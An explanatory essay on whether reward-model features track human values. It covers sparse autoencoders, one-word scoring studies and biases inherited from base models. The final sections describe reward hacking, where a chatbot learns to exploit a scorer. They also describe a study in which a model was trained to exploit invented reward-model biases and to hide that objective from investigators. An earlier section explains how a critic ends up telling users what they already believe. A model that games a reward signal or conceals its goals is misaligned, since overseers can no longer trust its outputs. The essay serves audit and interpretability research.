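A reward model can score the kinder of two replies higher because of its bullet points rather than its kindness. The model usually outputs only a number, so researchers have to look inside it to find out what the number depends on. They look for features, which are patterns of activity in the network that respond to something in the text, such as French words, apologies or arithmetic.

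Suppose a reward model has a feature that its developers call "honesty". To match what people value, the feature has to be more active on honest replies than on dishonest ones. It also has to raise the score, since a network can represent honesty without using it to score replies. Both conditions must also hold on replies unlike those in the training data, including ones that a chatbot learns to write because they score well.

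A feature that seems to represent honesty might only track something that usually accompanies it, such as a careful tone or a longer answer. Or it might have no stable meaning, for example if it responds to admissions of ignorance in medical replies and to semicolons in legal ones.

### The pointers problem

The pointers problem, which Wentworth described in 2020, is a theoretical reason to expect a poor match. People value things in their own models of the world, not the sights and sounds that reach them. For example, a mother wants her son to be happy at a distant university. She hears only his cheerful voice on the phone, but she would be upset to learn he was faking it. For a machine to pursue what she wants, its own model needs a variable that corresponds to his happiness. The machine also has to identify that variable, and most of the examples she could give it would fit the cheerful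 voice equally well.

One reply is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which says that different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts. For example, an alien who studied the Earth would probably end up with a concept of trees. *What Values May an AI Learn?*, an essay from January 2026, applies the hypothesis to an imaginary chatbot with two main parts, a model that predicts how users will respond and a critic that reads the model's internal activity and predicts reward.

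In a comment on the essay, Wentworth argued that the hypothesis applies mainly to the model. Trees are part of the environment, so the concept of a tree is useful to anything that predicts the environment. The critic is fitted to the reward signal, so it learns whatever predicts reward. It will largely use the model's concepts, because it takes them as input. But rewards usually contain much less structure to learn from than camera images, because each reward is a single number.

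The choices that developers use to train reward models also carry little information. A choice between two replies carries at most one bit, so a dataset of 77,000 choices contains at most 77,000 bits, about as much as 9,600 characters of plain text. That may be enough to select from concepts a network already has, but it is very little for building a concept of honesty from scratch. Another commenter replied that rewards can still convey a lot over the course of training if a capable judge assigns them using detailed criteria.

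Even if the model has the right concept, the critic may use a different one. The essay points out that a chatbot's model probably represents both what is true and what the user believes, so the critic could compare a reply with either. Suppose annotators compare 1,000 pairs of replies, each with one true reply and one false one, and choose the reply that fits their own beliefs 90% of the time. Their beliefs are right about 900 of the pairs and wrong about 100. A critic that always favours the true reply then predicts

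900 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.1 = 820

choices correctly, while a critic that favours whatever the annotator believes predicts 900. The two comparisons are about equally complicated, so training favours telling people what they already think.

Letting annotators check the facts would narrow the gap. If they were wrong about only ten pairs, the totals would be 892 and 900, and the concept the critic learned might depend mostly on which was easier to learn.

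### A head start from language models

Developers usually build a reward model from a trained language model, replacing the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score. Unlike the essay's critic, which starts from nothing, this network has already learned from a huge amount of human writing about honesty, kindness and fairness. Training on preferences may therefore only have to connect the score to concepts the network already has.

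There is some evidence that the features inside a reward model match human values. *SparseRM* (2025) identified the features of Google's Gemma 2 that most strongly separated good answers from bad ones on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. Four of the top ten concerned whether a statement was correct. But the ten also included a feature for jokes and pranks and another for concluding or summarising statements. Both could be useful on this test without having much to do with truth.

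Having the right concept doesn't guarantee that training will use it, because two replies usually differ in many ways at once. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Anyone would guess that she liked the small classes, not that Brown comes earlier in the alphabet. Language models can also explain a choice sensibly when asked in words, but the standard way of fitting a preference model treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible reason.

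Suppose the more accurate reply is also the longer one in every training pair. A reward model with a weight of 1 on accuracy and 0 on length predicts the choices exactly as well as one with those weights reversed, or one with 0.5 on each. If training penalises the sum of the squared weights, as it often does, the model will end up with 0.5 on each, because 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, while 1² + 0² = 1. A short, correct reply will then get the same score as a long, wrong one.

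### Scoring every one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten open reward models on very unusual replies by scoring every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads. There are about 128,000 for reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

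Two reward models from the same developer scored words very differently. The one built on Gemma gave some of its highest scores to "love", "wonder", "hope" and "sonder", an obscure word for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as your own. The one built on Llama scored "freedom" highest. The lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence in the Gemma version, and mostly to scraps of computer code in the Llama version.

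Both reward models also gave very low scores to words for minority groups, such as "blacks" in one case and "homosexuals" in the other. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear disproportionately often in replies that annotators rejected as harmful. If so, the models learned to penalise mentions of a group, although the annotators were objecting to hostility towards it.

The researchers then compared the scores with 1.8 million human judgements from EloEverything, a website where people choose which of two things they rank higher. The judgements covered more than 7,000 items. The average correlation (Kendall's tau) between a reward model's ranking and the human ranking was 0.29. Ignoring ties, this means the two rankings put about 65% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The reward models agreed with each other on about 78% of pairs.

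Some of the disagreements were large. People ranked "Universe" first and "Gravity" seventh, while the reward models ranked each 320th on average. People ranked "Black people" about 203rd, but the reward models' average was 6,591st. Five of the ten reward models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and one ranked "Sports bra" first.

The website's users aren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures and answered a slightly different question. "Black people" is a strange answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, but so is "Gravity", which did far better.

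Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, which may be left over from the language models' training to predict text. The pattern could also partly reflect the fact that positive words are more common. After the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word was, the effect remained in eight of the ten reward models when the question was about the worst thing ever, but in only two when it was about the best.

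### What the base model leaves behind

In a 2026 study, Christian and colleagues traced the difference between "love" and "freedom" back to the language models that the reward models were built from. They ran the formula for training with a penalty backwards. With β again standing for the strength of the penalty, this gives the reward that would turn any one language model into another:

r = β log(new probability ÷ old probability) + a constant.

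Suppose Gemma answers "Freedom" 10% of the time and Llama 60% of the time. With β = 1 and the constant set to 0, the reward for "Freedom" is log 6, or about 1.8. A nonsense token with a probability of one in a trillion in Gemma and one in a billion in Llama would get about 6.9, even though both models would almost never produce it. The researchers therefore multiplied each reward by the token's average probability in the two models, which gives "Freedom" about 0.63 and the nonsense token almost 0.

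They applied this method to a small Gemma model and a small Llama model. Of more than 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" had the highest result and "Love" the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. They then compared 21 pairs of Gemma and Llama models of different sizes, and "Freedom" had a higher result than "Love" in every pair. The gap generally grew with model size.

To test whether training on more preferences removes the difference, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same preference data and settings for both. They measured the gap between the models by how highly each ranked words about achievement and words about relationships. The gap narrowed at first, but in the run they followed most closely, it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training.

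The final gap was smaller with larger datasets, and training on roughly 100,000 choices removed most of it. But reward models built on Qwen, another family of language models, still differed from the other two after 100,000 choices. A pair of reward models from a different group showed a large gap after more than 630,000 choices, possibly because that group's training method is designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities.

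The annotators' choices must not have determined how to rank freedom and love as one-word answers, and the ranking came instead from the language models' earlier training. Either ranking might match the one the annotators would have given. But the earlier training that gives a reward model concepts like love also affects how highly it scores them.

### Breaking the score into features

Researchers can't tell from a reward model's scores alone which features produced them, so they often use a sparse autoencoder. They train it to describe a network's activity as a mixture of a few patterns from a long list, accurately enough to reconstruct the activity from the description. Each pattern is a feature, and people or language models name it by looking at the texts that activate it most.

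Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, used sparse autoencoders to study the annotators' choices themselves. For each pair of replies in seven datasets, they converted both texts into lists of numbers, took the difference, and described that difference using, on average, four of 32 features. GPT-5 wrote a label for each feature. The researchers then estimated how much each feature affected a reply's chance of being chosen, after controlling for its length.

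They found that different datasets contain conflicting preferences. In one of Anthropic's datasets, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered a reply's chance of being preferred by 14 percentage points. On LMArena, a website where the public compares chatbots, refusing a request lowered it by 31 points, while headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19. Developers often mix datasets like these, so a reward model could be trained on contradictory preferences about when to refuse.

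These features averaged 0.672 at predicting people's choices, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A reward model trained from Llama averaged 0.766. So a few features with readable names achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

The labels fit the annotators' explanations to some extent. In a dataset where annotators had explained their choices, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the four active features. But 33.3% matched at least one of four inactive features picked at random, so some labels must be broad enough to fit many explanations by chance.

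Reading these features as values is also risky. In one dataset, a reply's chance of winning was 34 points lower when it emphasised sustainability. The annotators may have cared about the environment but wanted help with something else. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure any of the features caused people's choices.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a sparse autoencoder into the reward model itself. The larger version describes each reply using 192 out of about 65,000 features, and the score is a weighted sum of how active they are:

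r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …,

where z is a feature's activity and w is its weight. One feature, which GPT-4o labelled as ethical considerations, responds to passages about privacy, respect and responsible communication. Another responds to calculations and programming, and has a small positive weight. That makes sense as a way to predict choices, since a reply that shows its working is often better. But a wrong calculation may well activate the feature too, in which case it raises the score of some bad answers.

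### What a name can show

Some developers build named dimensions into a reward model. They collect separate ratings of each reply for qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and verbosity, train the model to predict each rating, and combine the predictions in a weighted sum. They can then see, for example, that a reply scored well on helpfulness but badly on honesty. Zhang and colleagues object that each dimension is still opaque, because nothing shows which features of the text produced its rating.

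A dimension's name only describes the question that the raters answered. Suppose they judge 500 replies honest and 500 dishonest, and 90% of the honest ones contain a phrase like "I'm not sure", compared with 10% of the dishonest ones. A dimension that detects only such phrases will match the raters' judgments 90% of the time, both on these replies and on any new set like them. But a chatbot trained to score well on it could learn to start every reply with "I'm not sure", and the dimension would then rate all of its lies as honest.

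ArmoRM, one of the ten reward models that Christian and colleagues tested, treats different aspects of people's preferences separately. It scored *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about mathematics and minds, higher than any other item from the ranking website as the greatest thing ever. Having separate dimensions didn't prevent this eccentric result, though each dimension may still have tracked what its name suggests, since the test used the total score.

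The labels that language models write for features have a similar weakness. Movva and colleagues had a second language model use each label to judge 300 new pairs of replies, and kept the label if those judgements correlated significantly with the feature's activity. With 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 would be enough, so a label could pass while accounting for only about 3% of the variation in its feature. Many probably do much better, and the researchers treat the labels only as a starting point.

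Wojtowicz and colleagues instead name the dimensions first, then look for them in the network. A language model lists reasons for choosing each option in a large set of pairs and condenses them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films. The researchers then find the direction in a network's internal representation that best fits each dimension. The dimensions captured 14–17% of the variation in how the options differed for moral dilemmas, films and wines, but only 6% for chatbot replies. People may not care about most of the other 94%, but a reward model could still use it.

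They tested the dimensions on moral dilemmas and films, in two experiments with about 450 people each. A preference model limited to the named dimensions predicted people's later choices better than one limited to random dimensions. The researchers also showed people what the model had inferred from each choice and let them correct it. For instance, someone who picked a film because of its director could reject the inference that she likes emotional films. These corrections could improve the predictions further. They also provide evidence that choices alone can't, because they distinguish between reasons that fit the same choices.

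### Changing one thing at a time

To find out whether a feature tracks a value or a correlate, researchers have to separate the two. Take a feature labelled "accuracy". A researcher could change one date in a reply so that a true statement becomes false, while the tone, length and vocabulary stay the same. She could also make a reply more hesitant without changing any of its facts. What happens to the feature's activity depends on what it tracks:

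| Change to the reply | Tracks accuracy | Tracks a confident tone | Has no stable meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true statement becomes false | Falls | Stays the same | Depends on the topic |
| The same facts, stated hesitantly | Stays the same | Falls | Depends on the topic |

Next, she should turn the feature up and down inside the network to check that it affects the score. Finally, she should repeat the tests on unfamiliar topics and on replies written specifically to activate the feature. No published study seems to do all of this for a feature named after a human value, but researchers have tried several of the steps.

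Zhang and colleagues changed the weights on a set of safety-related features. The scores shifted as expected on a dataset chosen for the test and barely changed on the original data, so these features are active mainly where they should be. But the shift in the score follows from the formula, whatever the features track. If a feature's activity is 2 and its weight rises by 0.5, the score rises by 1. A feature that responded only to words like "weapon" could also pass this test.

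Researchers can also change the training data. *SAFER* (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on a reward model's activity, looked for safety features that differed between chosen and rejected replies, and used them to select which training pairs to corrupt or remove. Movva and colleagues did something similar with LMArena's preference against refusals. They relabelled the harmful examples and got a 37% gain in safety on RewardBench 2, with no loss of overall performance. This is good evidence that the feature identifies examples that make reward models less safe. It is weaker evidence that the retrained reward model recognises harm, since a model that simply favoured refusals whenever a request sounded dangerous might also do well on safety questions.

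*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tested whether a reward model's correct judgements survive small changes. The researchers took cases that the model had judged correctly and altered them in three ways. Features from a sparse autoencoder distinguished the altered cases from the normal ones better than the network's raw activity did. This could help developers detect when a score has become unreliable, but a stable feature can still track something other than human values.

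The most demanding test is to search for the highest-scoring replies. An early study, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, identified the features that most raised or lowered the score of a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The researchers then used these features to write a "jailbreak" reply by hand.

Christian and colleagues automated the search for high-scoring replies. For the question "What is the best thing ever?", the highest-scoring reply they reported was an ungrammatical string about authentic love and beautiful imperfections, ending "Cheers friend!" Almost nobody would choose this over a sensible answer. Part of the score probably tracks warmth, which good answers to this question usually have but which isn't what makes them good.

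### Finding a chatbot that plays to the scorer

A mismatch between a reward model and human values does more harm once a chatbot learns to exploit it, and the chatbot's developers may not notice. In 2025, researchers tested whether investigators could detect this. They trained a language model on 52 false claims about what reward models favour, including that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate, even when chocolate is inappropriate. They then trained the model to hide what it had learned and had other researchers try to work out its hidden objective.

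*Diff Mining* (2026) examined this kind of model by comparing how strongly it favours each token before and after the extra training. "Chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that featured in another of the false claims, were among the tokens that stood out. Several of the top tokens were versions of "AI", which pointed to what the claims had in common.

The claims were invented, so this isn't evidence that real reward models favour chocolate. But the chatbot is like the critic that learned what users believe instead of what is true. It has learned what a scorer supposedly likes, and in most cake recipes nobody would notice the difference. Comparing the chatbot with an earlier version can reveal the habit, but anyone who has only the finished chatbot needs another method.
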